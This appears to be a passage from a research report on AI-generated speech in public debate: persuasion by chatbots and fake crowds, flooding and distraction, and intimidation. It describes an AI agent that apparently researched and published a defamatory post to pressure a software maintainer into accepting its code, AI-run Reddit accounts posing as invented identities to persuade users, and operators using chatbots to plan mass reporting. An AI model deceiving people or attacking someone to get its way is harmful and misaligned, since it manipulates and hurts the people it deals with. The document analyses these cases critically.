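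The effect on an electorate is roughly the share of voters who take part multiplied by the effect on those voters. If 1 per cent of voters had a conversation as effective as the open one in Velez's experiment, the electorate would move by 0.01 × 21, or 0.21 percentage points. Among a million voters, 10,000 would talk and about 2,100 would change sides. If the effect faded as it did in the study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, about 840 of them would still hold their new view a month later. Moving this electorate by one point would take nearly 48,000 conversations.

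Even this may overstate the effect. People who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change. Such discussions are also rare. About 0.5 per cent of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, according to an Anthropic analysis cited by Velez and colleagues.

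A small audience is much easier to reach. If 40 people plan to attend Ruth's council meeting and the operator draws ten of them into conversation, the same effect would shift opinion among the 40 by about five percentage points, or two people. Reach hardly matters when the operator wants something from one person, as in the approaches to possible informants in Syria.

### Strangers in a thread

An AI-run account in a thread differs from the assistant that Velez and colleagues studied. The account doesn't have to wait for an opening, because Ruth raised the traffic count herself and the people reading her post are already interested in it. It can argue openly for its side as long as it hides who is arguing. But people chose to use the assistant and had a month to get used to it, whereas Tom is a stranger whom anyone can scroll past. The experiment also did not cover bystanders, who may outnumber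 the people arguing in a public thread. It is good evidence that occasional asides from a helpful chatbot do little, but it did not test how an account would fare in an argument already under way.

People's beliefs about the speaker also affect whether they are persuaded. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that telling Americans ChatGPT was biased against their party cut its success in correcting an economic misconception by 28 per cent. Tom, who has two children and no declared party, would be harder to dismiss as biased.

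### The Zurich experiment

The closest thing to a test on strangers took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there for others to challenge, and award a "delta" to any reply that makes them reconsider. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly joined these discussions with AI-run accounts. They describe the results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

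Software first removed posts that the models could not answer without knowledge of events after 2023. It then randomly assigned each remaining post to receive one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post itself. For personalised replies, another model processed the author's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system generated 16 candidate replies, and a further model selected one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply before it was posted, usually about 15 minutes after the original post.

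Personalised replies earned a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic ones 17 per cent, and those imitating the forum's successful comments 9 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for human comments. Personal details again made almost no difference. The generic replies did better than 96 per cent of the forum's experts, users who had earned at least 30 deltas.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers randomised the three kinds of AI reply but had no random group of human replies, so the human rate includes hurried comments as well as careful ones. They commented on 1,061 posts and dropped those that were later deleted, which left 478. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high. Everyone who posts on this forum has asked to hear the other side, which Ruth did not. A delta may also mark only a small concession.

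The accounts also posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Some of their success may have come from these invented identities rather than their arguments. That would also be worrying, since operators can make up identities just as easily.

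The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in late April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the main objection was that users had not consented to take part. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. The university at first stood by its approval of the study, though it gave the lead researcher a warning. It later said the results would remain unpublished and its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

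Reddit removed the accounts and their comments. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers permanently gave up their dataset, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, so outsiders probably can't check the results. Ethics committees are also unlikely to approve a repeat. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because a covert test in a real discussion would show most directly how well an account like Tom works.

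The researchers wrote that no forum user ever raised the possibility that AI had written the comments, but Reddit told Research Live that it was able to identify most of the accounts. Both may be true, because a platform can see much more than a reader can.

A milder Reddit experiment found little influence. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), accounts that appeared to be humans or bots gave users symbolic awards, with a note that praised their logic, emotional sensitivity or moral integrity, or said they had won a random draw. The awards did not make users more active, and a bot's award for winning the draw could make them less active. But awards did encourage users to talk to each other directly. These results do not contradict the Zurich figures, because a symbolic award is a much weaker way to influence people than a conversation.

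### Why apparent agreement persuades

One reason to follow a crowd is that independent people seldom all make the same mistake. Suppose Ruth thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of being right about the August traffic count, and that each of her neighbours gets such things right 60 per cent of the time. Each neighbour who disagrees multiplies the odds that she is wrong by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If Tom and his three friends all disagree, the odds become 1.5⁴, or about 5.1 to 1, so she should think there is an 84 per cent chance that she is wrong.

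Her reasoning is sound, but the accounts are not independent, because one operator runs all four. Together they count as one opinion at most, which would justify only 60 per cent. If the operator would have said the same thing whatever the truth was, they count for nothing, and she should stay at 50. Schroeder and colleagues make the same point about the "wisdom of crowds", in which the combined judgement of many people can beat that of experts, but only if those people judge independently. They also argue that people adjust to what their peers seem to think more than to evidence. That would give a false crowd some influence even on matters of taste, where nobody can be mistaken.

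### Several AI speakers against one

A second AI speaker can help or hurt the persuader, depending on how it behaves. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), an AI tried to persuade a human participant while another AI listened in the same role as the participant. People changed their attitudes more when the second AI gave way than when it held out. When it held out to the end, people's attitudes to eating habits changed less than with no second AI. Even when it gave way later, people were less receptive during the first turns, while it was still resisting. Tom avoids this problem by presenting himself to Ruth as a doubter who has already changed his mind.

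*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment in which 127 people joined group chats with three GPT-4o agents. In some chats all three agents opposed the participant throughout, in others one opposed and two agreed, and in the rest the two supporters changed sides one after the other. On factual questions, the unanimous agents produced the fastest and largest changes of opinion, and the lone dissenter produced the smallest. On questions of value, such as policy preferences, the differences were small and inconsistent. When agents switched sides one by one, people were more confident by the end, as if evidence had been building up.

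The clearest of these results concerns how much opinions changed in either direction. When Lee and Lee took direction into account, the difference between the unanimous agents and the gradual switchers fell just short of statistical significance. Direction matters because some participants hardened their original views, often because the agents sounded repetitive or scripted and made them suspect coordinated pressure. An agent that changed sides without explanation could also arouse suspicion. The experiment did not test a single agent, so it cannot show that three are more persuasive than one.

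People also rely more on a panel of AI advisers when more of its members agree. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), this effect was strongest in a task about income, where participants were more likely to think the AI was knowledgeable. Part of the effect was sensible trust in a majority. But in some tasks, people who reported feeling more social pressure relied on the majority more, which suggests conformity as well.

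### AI agents in human groups

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied larger groups, though in a non-political game. Everyone described the same abstract shape. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired players at random and showed them each other's descriptions and a similarity score. Over time, groups tended to settle on common wording.

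The effect of AI agents depended on their share of the group. When they made up one-eighth of it, agreement was 8 per cent stronger than in an all-human group, and the group settled mainly on the humans' wording. At one-third, agreement fell by 23 per cent, and at one-half by about 15 per cent. At three-quarters, agreement recovered, but the group settled on the agents' wording. Humans who led the agreement saw a rabbit in the shape, while the agents listed triangles and squares.

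When AI agents made up one-third of a group, they still supplied 61 per cent of its final vocabulary. The agents began with similar descriptions, probably because of their shared training, and changed them less than humans did. People at first resisted phrases from partners they took to be AI, but adopted those phrases as they became common in the group.

These proportions cannot be treated as thresholds for taking over a political forum, because the players had no earlier opinion about the shape to defend and the similarity score rewarded them for agreeing. Ruth's neighbours already have opinions about parking and get no such reward. The agents in the game also had no common goal, whereas an operator would give its agents one. The result at one-third may be the most relevant to real operations, because an operator who only wants to stop a group from agreeing would not need a majority of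 its members.

### Who sees the crowd

A false crowd also has to reach people it might convince. According to figures Schroeder and colleagues cite, 1 per cent of Twitter users saw 70 per cent of the content from the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. That means the average user in that group saw about 230 times as much as the average user outside it. Most people received almost none, as in Velez's experiment.

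The Russian campaign also aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust, which a test of opinions and turnout could miss, so Schroeder and colleagues do not conclude that it failed entirely. AI would let a similar campaign try many more approaches, but an operator who used AI only to post more replies in the same threads would mostly reach the same 1 per cent.

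## How can AI-generated speech distract or drown out a discussion?

Without changing anyone's opinion, AI-generated speech can bury the comments people came to read, shift a discussion to another subject, or use up the time of those who have to read it all. The best evidence of distraction as a strategy comes from China, where government employees wrote the posts themselves. The evidence on AI comes mostly from public consultations, where it is often unclear whether AI wrote the comments or whether anyone meant to distract.

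### China's government commenters

*How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) used leaked emails to test a long-held belief among journalists and scholars that the Chinese government paid as many as two million people to argue with its critics online. People called these commenters the 50c party because they were rumoured to earn half a yuan a post. An anonymous blogger had released the 2013 and 2014 correspondence of the Internet Propaganda Office in Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi Province. Commenters had sent the office copies of their posts to claim credit for them, so the emails contained 43,757 posts known to be government work.

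Almost none of the posts argued with anyone. The researchers sorted a random sample of 200 by hand and found no arguments and no taunting of foreign countries. About 80 per cent of posts across the archive were what they called cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and thanks to revolutionary martyrs. More than 200 government offices supplied nearly all the posts, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone earned half a yuan per post.

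King and colleagues then looked for similar accounts in 100 randomly chosen counties and again found mostly cheerleading (64 per cent) and little argument (4 per cent). To check that they had found the right people, they sent account holders a flattering private message asking whether they had experience of guiding public opinion. Of those who answered, 59 per cent said yes, compared with 57 per cent of commenters known from the leak and 19 per cent of other users.

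The researchers estimated that government commenters across China wrote 448 million posts in 2013. They assumed that commenters elsewhere wrote about as many posts per internet user as those in Zhanggong, so the estimate depends heavily on one district. About 212 million of the posts went to commercial social media sites, which carried some 80 billion posts a year. The article gives the government's share of posts on these sites as 1 in 178, but that ratio fits the full 448 million, and the share for 212 million would be about 1 in 380.

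Even at 1 in 380, the posts could matter because they came in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office circulated three popular posts about the violence at 5.30 pm. By 8 pm it was reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development. Another 3,500 posts followed a railway explosion in Urumqi. More than 18,000, over 40 per cent of the archive, were about the Qingming festival, when people honour the dead and protests have often started.

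King and colleagues inferred that the government wanted to distract people from anything that might bring crowds onto the streets. They reasoned that arguing with someone tends to prolong the argument, whereas changing the subject often ends it. The emails offer some support, since they included instructions for commenters to "actively guide public opinion during emergency events". But King and colleagues accepted that some of the posting may have been routine work by unmotivated propaganda staff, and they could not measure whether the posts distracted anyone.

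Chinese internet users were looking for the wrong signs when they tried to identify members of the 50c party. In a sample of posts by people accused of belonging to it, 65 per cent were arguments or taunts, which the real commenters almost always avoided. Cheerful, off-topic posts seem to have aroused less suspicion than disagreement.

### Flooding as censorship

Margaret Roberts, who co-wrote the article, treats flooding as a form of censorship, alongside fear (punishing people for what they say) and friction (making material slow or awkward to find). She told Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction* that friction and flooding work because most internet users are impatient, so a small difference in convenience can greatly change what they read. Flooding leaves a post in place, whereas deleting it can backfire by showing people that the government has something to hide.

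In Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored*, Roberts compares this to a tax on information that determined people will pay and most others won't. Ruth's friends might scroll up through ninety comments to find her question about the traffic count, but a neighbour glancing at the thread probably wouldn't.

In a review of the research, *Information Control in Autocracies*, Talgatova (2026) finds no definitive answer on how information control affects public opinion or the stability of governments in the long run. She adds that people may stop taking part altogether if a flood of content makes them distrust everything they read.

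### Burying comments

Suppose 200 residents comment on the bus lane and an operator adds 800 generated comments. Someone who reads 50 of the 1,000 comments at random should expect to see 10 genuine ones. Readers are most likely to miss points that only a few people make. If five residents mention the August traffic count, the chance of seeing at least one of their comments in a sample of 50 falls from 77 per cent without the generated comments to 23 per cent with them. The generated comments don't have to be false, convincing or about traffic to have this effect.

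Few people read comments at random, however. Many platforms put the comments with the most likes and replies first. If nobody responds to the generated comments, this ranking pushes them down, and the first 50 may all be genuine. But an operator with 800 accounts can give 50 generated comments 16 likes each, using only one like per account. In a town group where neighbours' comments rarely get more than ten likes, those would be the first 50 comments a reader sees. Real people can push a provocative comment even higher by replying to it, because angry replies usually count as engagement. On platforms that show the newest comments first, the operator can keep generated comments at the top simply by continuing to post.

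Ranking can also hide a flood of AI-generated comments in a way that hurts ordinary users. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that if AI text fills people's feeds, platforms and readers may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame to decide what deserves attention. That would hide most of the 800 comments, and probably Ruth's as well, since she is a florist with few followers. Schroeder and colleagues are making a projection, and they note that renewed reliance on professional journalism could offset some of the harm.

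### Diverting a thread

One well-chosen question may be enough to divert a discussion. An account could reasonably ask Ruth whether the August count included bicycles. Someone answers that cyclists ignore the lights anyway, the account asks whether the police ever fine them, and soon the thread is about policing. Each comment follows from the last, and a moderator would struggle to name a rule that anyone has broken.

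A live system can distract people better than prepared material can, because a side question works best when it fits what somebody has just said. The Zhanggong commenters reacted to events within hours but did not tailor their posts to individual users. The AI agents that The New York Times exposed in September 2026 came closer to doing this, since they reportedly answered other users and inflamed discussions. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the agents' operators wanted to change the subject or win the argument.

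One question about bicycles, like one complaint about the Christmas lights, doesn't prove that the poster meant to distract anyone. It would be stronger evidence if the same few accounts appeared in several threads and led each one away from the traffic count.

### Using up officials' time

A flood of comments can also exhaust the people who have to read it. US federal agencies must consider and respond to all significant comments on a proposed rule. They use software that groups similar comments, so that staff can deal with thousands of copies of a form letter together. A Brookings article warns that AI can make each comment different enough to strain these tools, and that this might appeal to advocates who want to delay a rule. If staff had to read each comment separately, at three minutes each, 1,000 comments would take fifty hours.

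Some agencies have turned to AI themselves. According to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a rule. This saves reading time but carries a legal risk, because agencies must be able to show reasoned decision-making and generally can't see how such a model reached its conclusion.

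So far, much of the extra work seems to come from people who simply want an answer. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions in which AI may have helped cause a surge in demand. Some German social courts largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025, and Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Complaints to the UK's housing ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site that covered the research. The researchers do not claim to have proved that AI caused the surges, and only some of those they charted began around ChatGPT's release in 2022.

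A senior caseworker for a Labour MP said in a Guardian report, which InternetUA translated, that half the emails reaching the office were some form of AI and that these took longer to read and answer. The senders are not operators, and many may have a good case that they could not have put into writing before. But an operator's letters would be hard to tell from theirs.

### Floods in public consultations

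A 2023 UK government consultation on smoking and youth vaping received 118,756 responses, and the health department classed 90,835 of them as fraudulent. If it had counted them all, 81.3 per cent of respondents would have appeared to oppose restrictions on disposable vapes, but 79.6 per cent of the 27,921 responses it accepted supported restrictions. These figures come from research by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, which the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes as the first documented evidence of large-scale automated interference in such a consultation.

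Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) points out that the study does not identify the technology that produced the responses, although the Guardian attributed them to AI. Every flagged response consisted of multiple-choice answers with no written text, and all but two answered only three questions, which a simple script could have done. The department said that fraudulent responses did not fit the path a person would take through the form, and that many were duplicates sent rapidly from a few internet addresses. It withheld the technical data, so Maani and Gilmore could not check its classification or tell who was responsible. Whoever sent the responses seems to have wanted to outnumber the other side, which is more an attempt to fake consensus than to distract. The department discarded the responses, and the ban went ahead.

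AI probably played a larger part in a Californian case. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, was considering a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. It received more than 20,000 comments against the plan through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology. The district's board rejected the plan 7 to 5. Canary Media reports that a public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, so it is clearer than in the British case that the campaign aimed to defeat the plan by showing the board a large opposition.

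It is less clear whether that opposition was real. The regulator contacted about 175 of the supposed senders, according to Planning Magazine. Only five replied, and three of them said they had sent nothing. Those replies are enough to justify an investigation, which state lawmakers have requested (CleanTechnica, 2026), but five are too few to estimate what share of the 20,000 emails was fake. The regulator did not definitively conclude that AI wrote them.

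Other reports are vaguer. *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Bloomberg's finding that campaigns about energy projects and green regulations often use automation and AI to generate comments, and that some agencies are considering ways to screen them out. *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2026) describes officials flooded with seemingly fake comments opposing renewable energy, but doesn't establish that AI wrote them.

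A high comment count can include comments that don't exist. Until September 2026, anyone commenting on Regulations.gov, the US government's site for proposed rules, could attach a file and state how many people it represented, up to 999,999. The site added that number to its public count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) report testing this on one proposal, where the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a plan to change the rules for federal grants, when the true figure was a little over 164,000.

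US law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to handle public comments in federal jobs, write in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that a large total can mask the few comments with information useful for improving a rule. A flood of comments could therefore do damage even if officials ignore the total, because they might miss one that identifies a mistake.

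### Crises

Operators have a strong reason to flood platforms with posts during a riot or a war, because people want news immediately and have little time to search for it. In the Zhanggong bursts, government employees did this by hand. Operators using AI have also commented on crises. The Iranian operation behind the seven fake journalists, for example, commented on the US-Iran war, but it relied on planted articles, which looks more like persuasion than an attempt to bury other people's posts.

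### Is deliberate flooding the main problem?

Attention was scarce long before language models. Tim Wu argued in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that speech itself is no longer scarce, and that speakers now compete for listeners' attention. On this view, adding 800 comments to a thread that already has 20,000 genuine ones may change little. Someone who reads 50 comments at random would still see about 48 genuine ones, and would almost certainly miss Ruth's with or without the flood.

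Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a related objection in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written before the 2024 US election. They argue that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but does not reduce the much higher cost of getting it into people's feeds. Their example is an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly affected the stock market. It spread because the account that posted it had a blue check on Twitter and verified accounts with large followings reposted it, so an old photograph of a bombing could have worked just as well.

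They also think that careless or questionable uses by ordinary people and companies deserve at least as much concern as malicious ones. Narayanan, in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, lists 50 processes that used to depend on writing taking effort, including public comments, petitions and forum posts. If a thousand residents each asked a chatbot for a page on the bus lane, the council would have as much to read as if an operator had sent all thousand pages.

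These objections are strongest for large platforms. An operator who joins Ruth's thread doesn't need to build an audience, because her neighbours are already reading it, and officials have to read the replies to a consultation. Ordinary AI text is also spread across every subject people care about, whereas an operator can post 800 comments under one question the night before a vote.

The sceptics are probably right about volume, since the public bodies that have reported being swamped so far mostly describe people pursuing their own claims and complaints. What would help still depends on whether the senders are people like these or operators trying to exhaust the staff. A clearer form or a faster answer might satisfy someone with a housing complaint, but an operator would just send more. Schmitz and colleagues expect that governments can stop most surges, though the quickest measures, such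 as fees, can also keep out people who need the service. A fee on comments would probably deter Ruth before it deterred an operator with a budget.

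## How is AI used to intimidate people, and does it silence them?

People have used AI to make realistic images of a target's death and to write personal attacks, and state-linked operators have used it to plan campaigns of false reports. Far fewer known cases involve a model exchanging messages with someone to frighten them. Many people censor themselves because of online abuse, but nobody seems to have measured whether AI-generated abuse silences more people than other online abuse does.

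### The Twitch hate raids

In the summer of 2021, streamers on the livestreaming site Twitch began to see their chatrooms fill with racist messages from unfamiliar accounts, in attacks that users called hate raids. For *Hate Raids on Twitch*, Han, Seering and colleagues (2023) collected almost 245 million chat messages from 9,664 popular channels over two weeks that September. They started with messages from suspected bots on a list that streamers had compiled, then searched for near-identical messages from other accounts, and found 60 raids on 57 channels.

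A typical raid used 32 accounts to post 36 messages, and most raids were over in less than 16 seconds. Nearly all the bots had names like "y9y7n18r0g6raem", and most posted only one message. The bots didn't need to look like real users, because a raid that short could fill the chat before a moderator could do much about it.

The messages were violent but rarely personal. All but one of the raids included racism against Black people, usually as threats, yet only about a tenth of the raided streamers were Black. Han and colleagues call this reused material "canned hate". The raiders may have chosen their targets more carefully. Twitch lets streamers label their channels, and 9.6 per cent of the raided streams had a Black or African American label, compared with 0.2 per cent of the others. That is only about five streams, but LGBTQ+ labels were also more common among the raided channels.

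Seven Black or LGBTQ+ streamers told the researchers about more persistent and personal attacks. Some spread to other platforms or led to swatting, a false emergency call made to send police to someone's home. These streamers may have faced a different kind of raid from the ones the researchers counted, since the count left out channels averaging fewer than 100 viewers, which make up almost all of Twitch.

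Raids also became more sophisticated as volunteers built tools to block them. Two channels were raided twice within half an hour, with new text in the second raid. In a separate study, also called *Hate Raids on Twitch* (2023), some users suspected that the raiders were a mixture of bots and people. One recalled an attack that seemed like "a bunch of weird random occurrences" at the time and looked coordinated only in retrospect.

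### What a language model would change

With a language model, raiders could replace the canned text with replies to the streamer. Software could transcribe what the streamer was saying and have each of the 32 accounts respond in different words. If the streamer laughed off one insult, the next could be about the laugh. Schroeder and colleagues forecast this kind of harassment from swarms, but none of the operations that companies have exposed is known to have worked this way.

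AI has already removed some other limits on intimidation, such as language and stamina. The operator who used AI to approach possible informants in Syria without knowing Arabic could have threatened them as easily as offered them money. An agent can also harass someone around the clock, which a person would need helpers to do.

Even with AI, an operator still needs working accounts, and a model can't carry out a threat of violence. The operator also has to find personal details about the target, though this is often easy. For example, the stranger who told Ruth what time she locks up could have read it on the door of her shop.

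### Images, voices and personal details

Caitlin Roper works for Collective Shout, an Australian activist group that was campaigning against violent video games. In 2025 she received hundreds of harassing posts, most of them on X, including realistic images and videos of her own death. Some videos showed her in a blue floral dress that she owns and had worn in a newspaper photograph a few years earlier. The Star's *AI is making death threats way more realistic* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, describes her case and several others. Some of her harassers said they had used Grok, the chatbot from X's sister company xAI, to find out how to reach her and other women at home and in local cafes.

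The harassers traumatised Roper without stopping her from speaking. X removed some of the images and accounts but repeatedly told her that other posts showing her violent death broke no rules. When she posted examples herself, X locked her account for gratuitous gore, which silenced her temporarily.

Threats like these are older than current image generators. In 2023 someone sent a Florida judge a video of a character who looked and walked like her being hacked and shot to death, probably made with a tool from the game Grand Theft Auto 5. Such threats now take much less skill and material to make. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Times that one profile picture is now enough to make a convincing fake of someone, and cloning a voice takes less than a minute of audio. US state attorneys general have warned that AI makes swatting more precise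 and anonymous. A high school in Washington State locked down for 20 minutes after a caller used simulated gunfire to suggest that there was a shooter outside.

An operator can send a finished video during a live conversation. A chatbot can also supply the details for a threat on request. A Minneapolis lawyer said in July 2025 that Grok had given an anonymous social media user instructions for breaking into the lawyer's house, assaulting him and disposing of his body.

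### The agent and the software maintainer

The best-documented case of an AI system attacking someone for what they had just done involves a single agent. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software matplotlib, rejected a small code change from MJ Rathbun, the account of an AI agent that ran on a program called OpenClaw. The task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, as Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog at the time.

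Shambaugh describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, how an AI agent researched him and wrote a 1,100-word post that he considers defamatory, apparently to shame him into accepting its code. The agent published the post eight hours into a 59-hour stretch in which it was active day and night.

Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh quotes the operator's account in a follow-up reprinted by the AI Incident Database (2026). The operator had told the agent to fix scientific software and blog about it, and usually answered its questions with replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be an asshole.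 Shambaugh found none of the elaborate tricks people normally use to get past a model's safeguards. The operator had also switched between models from several developers, so no single developer could see everything the agent was doing.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. The agent worked too quickly for a person, made factual errors typical of a model, and later posted an apology. But the operator is anonymous, may have invented the whole story, and has not released a full record of the agent's activity. Whether the agent acted without direction may not matter much to future targets, because someone who wanted such an attack could ask an agent for one.

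The attack didn't silence Shambaugh, who spent hours that day writing a public reply. He credits this partly to luck and preparation. He had already worked out that the author was an AI agent, so he didn't think an obsessive person had written the post and might come after him. He had also removed his personal details from the databases of companies that sell them. He warned that "the next thousand people won't be ready". Speaking out still came at "tremendous cost to his privacy", according to an article from the Casualty Actuarial Society, and the news site Ars Technica apologised for a story about the attack that attributed AI-fabricated quotations to him.

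### False reports and forged authority

An operator can also silence people without frightening them. In mass reporting, many accounts complain to a platform that a target has broken its rules, to try to get an automated system or a busy moderator to suspend the target's account. AI can make each complaint look as if a different person wrote it.

The operator who used Claude to approach people in Syria also planned a campaign like this. The operator did approach people, but Anthropic does not report that anyone agreed to become an informant. The operator also picked out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghur region of western China. Only someone working with China's domestic security services could pressure them through those relatives, and Anthropic does not say that anyone did.

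The operator made detailed plans to target Uyghur journalists abroad, notably those at the *Uyghur Post*, by organising mass reporting, discrediting them as foreign fronts and using a network of bots to amplify the attacks. Anthropic gives no evidence that the operator carried out any of this. Claude declined some of the operator's other requests, including help with covert interrogation and with creating large numbers of fake personas.

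An Iranian surveillance unit used Claude to build a working bot for mass reporting on Telegram. Anthropic does not identify anyone whose account the bot got suspended.

Chinese law enforcement appears to have used false reports as one of dozens of tactics against critics at home and abroad. OpenAI learned of this from a user who asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". In one case described by Taiwan News, operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident in the United States that their statements had broken the law. In another, they forged documents from a US county court to try to get social media material taken down, but never fully carried out the plan. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained" (Axios, *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT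 to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*, 2026).

OpenAI found online activity that matched some of the tactics the user described, so the user probably didn't make them all up. It is less clear how much of the intimidation AI carried out. The user mentioned hundreds of staff as well as AI models, and a person could easily have written the immigration warning. ChatGPT's refusals may not have prevented much. It refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, but the user's later reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

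*AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, by OpenAI, argues that likes and retweets are the wrong way to judge Chinese operations. They are an especially poor measure of intimidation, since the false immigration warning had to reach only one person to work.

### How many people censor themselves

The most detailed recent figures come from a UN Women survey of women in public life, run from August to November 2025. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that 70 per cent of 641 women from 119 countries had experienced online violence in the course of their work. Online violence includes harassment, threats and the publication of private details. About 24 per cent of the 558 women who answered a question about AI said some of the abuse involved it. A second report from the survey, also titled *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026), found that 41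 per cent of the women censored themselves on social media to avoid abuse, and 19 per cent did so at work.

| Group | Reported AI-assisted abuse | Censored themselves on social media | Censored themselves at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists and media workers | 19% of 314 | 45% of 351 | 22% |
| Human rights defenders and activists | 28% of 309 | 43% of 329 | 20% |
| Writers and other public communicators | 30% of 119 | 50% of 121 | 26% |

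In a similar survey of 714 women journalists in 2020, 30 per cent said they censored themselves on social media. By 2025 the share had risen to 45 per cent. The increase is too large to be due to chance, and it coincides with the spread of language models, but it could also reflect harsher politics, weaker moderation or a different set of respondents. Over the same period, the share of women journalists who had experienced online violence rose only from 73 to 75 per cent. If AI caused the rise in self-censorship, it probably did so by making the abuse worse rather than by spreading it to more people.

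The 2020 figure also shows that ordinary abuse was silencing people well before ChatGPT. The groups that reported more AI-assisted abuse did not consistently censor themselves more. Activists reported it much more often than journalists did, yet were slightly less likely to censor themselves on social media. This comparison is crude because some women belonged to more than one group. Neither report compares women who had experienced AI-assisted abuse with similar women who had experienced only other kinds, which would be more informative.

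The answers about AI are also uncertain, because the researchers asked women to answer to the best of their knowledge, and someone who receives a threatening message usually can't tell whether AI wrote it. The question covered fake images as well as text, and 6 per cent of the women said they had been the target of deepfakes or other manipulated images. The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks and warn that the results can't be generalised. The figures don't include men's experiences or show politicians and scientists as separate groups.

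No study appears to have isolated the effect of AI-generated abuse on whether people keep speaking. An experiment would be hard to justify because researchers would have to threaten people.

### Do targets withdraw before anyone can tell?

Schroeder and colleagues suggest, without offering data, that by the time monitors can distinguish an AI campaign from genuine criticism, its targets may have withdrawn from public life. Testing this would require knowing when the abuse began, when the target withdrew, and when investigators identified the campaign. Roper and Shambaugh kept speaking, so their cases don't provide a withdrawal date. One journalist in the UN Women survey resigned in December 2023, "unable to cope with the relentless pressure", but she did not say whether AI was involved or whether anyone had investigated.

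We don't know how quickly people withdraw, but one message can be enough to make someone miss a meeting. There is better evidence that identifying AI accounts and the people who run them can be slow. The University of Zurich's accounts argued with Reddit users for four months before the public learned of them, and Shambaugh still doesn't know who ran the agent. A single private message like the one Ruth received may never be identified, because there is no campaign for a monitor to notice.

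Faster identification would help some targets more than others. Shambaugh was less afraid because he knew he was dealing with software. The Twitch streamers could see that accounts with names like "y9y7n18r0g6raem" were bots, but the raids still distressed them because somebody had chosen to send the bots.

### Real critics taken for bots

As people become more alert to AI-run accounts, they are more likely to mistake a human critic for a bot. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people could also call an opponent a bot deliberately, to discredit them. If a councillor dismissed Ruth's question about the August traffic count as the work of a bot, Ruth would have to prove she was real before anyone discussed the traffic.

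Chinese internet users have mistaken argumentative posters for members of the 50c party, reputedly paid government commenters. If readers now treat persistent disagreement as a sign of automation, they will make a similar mistake and often dismiss the people with the strongest objections.

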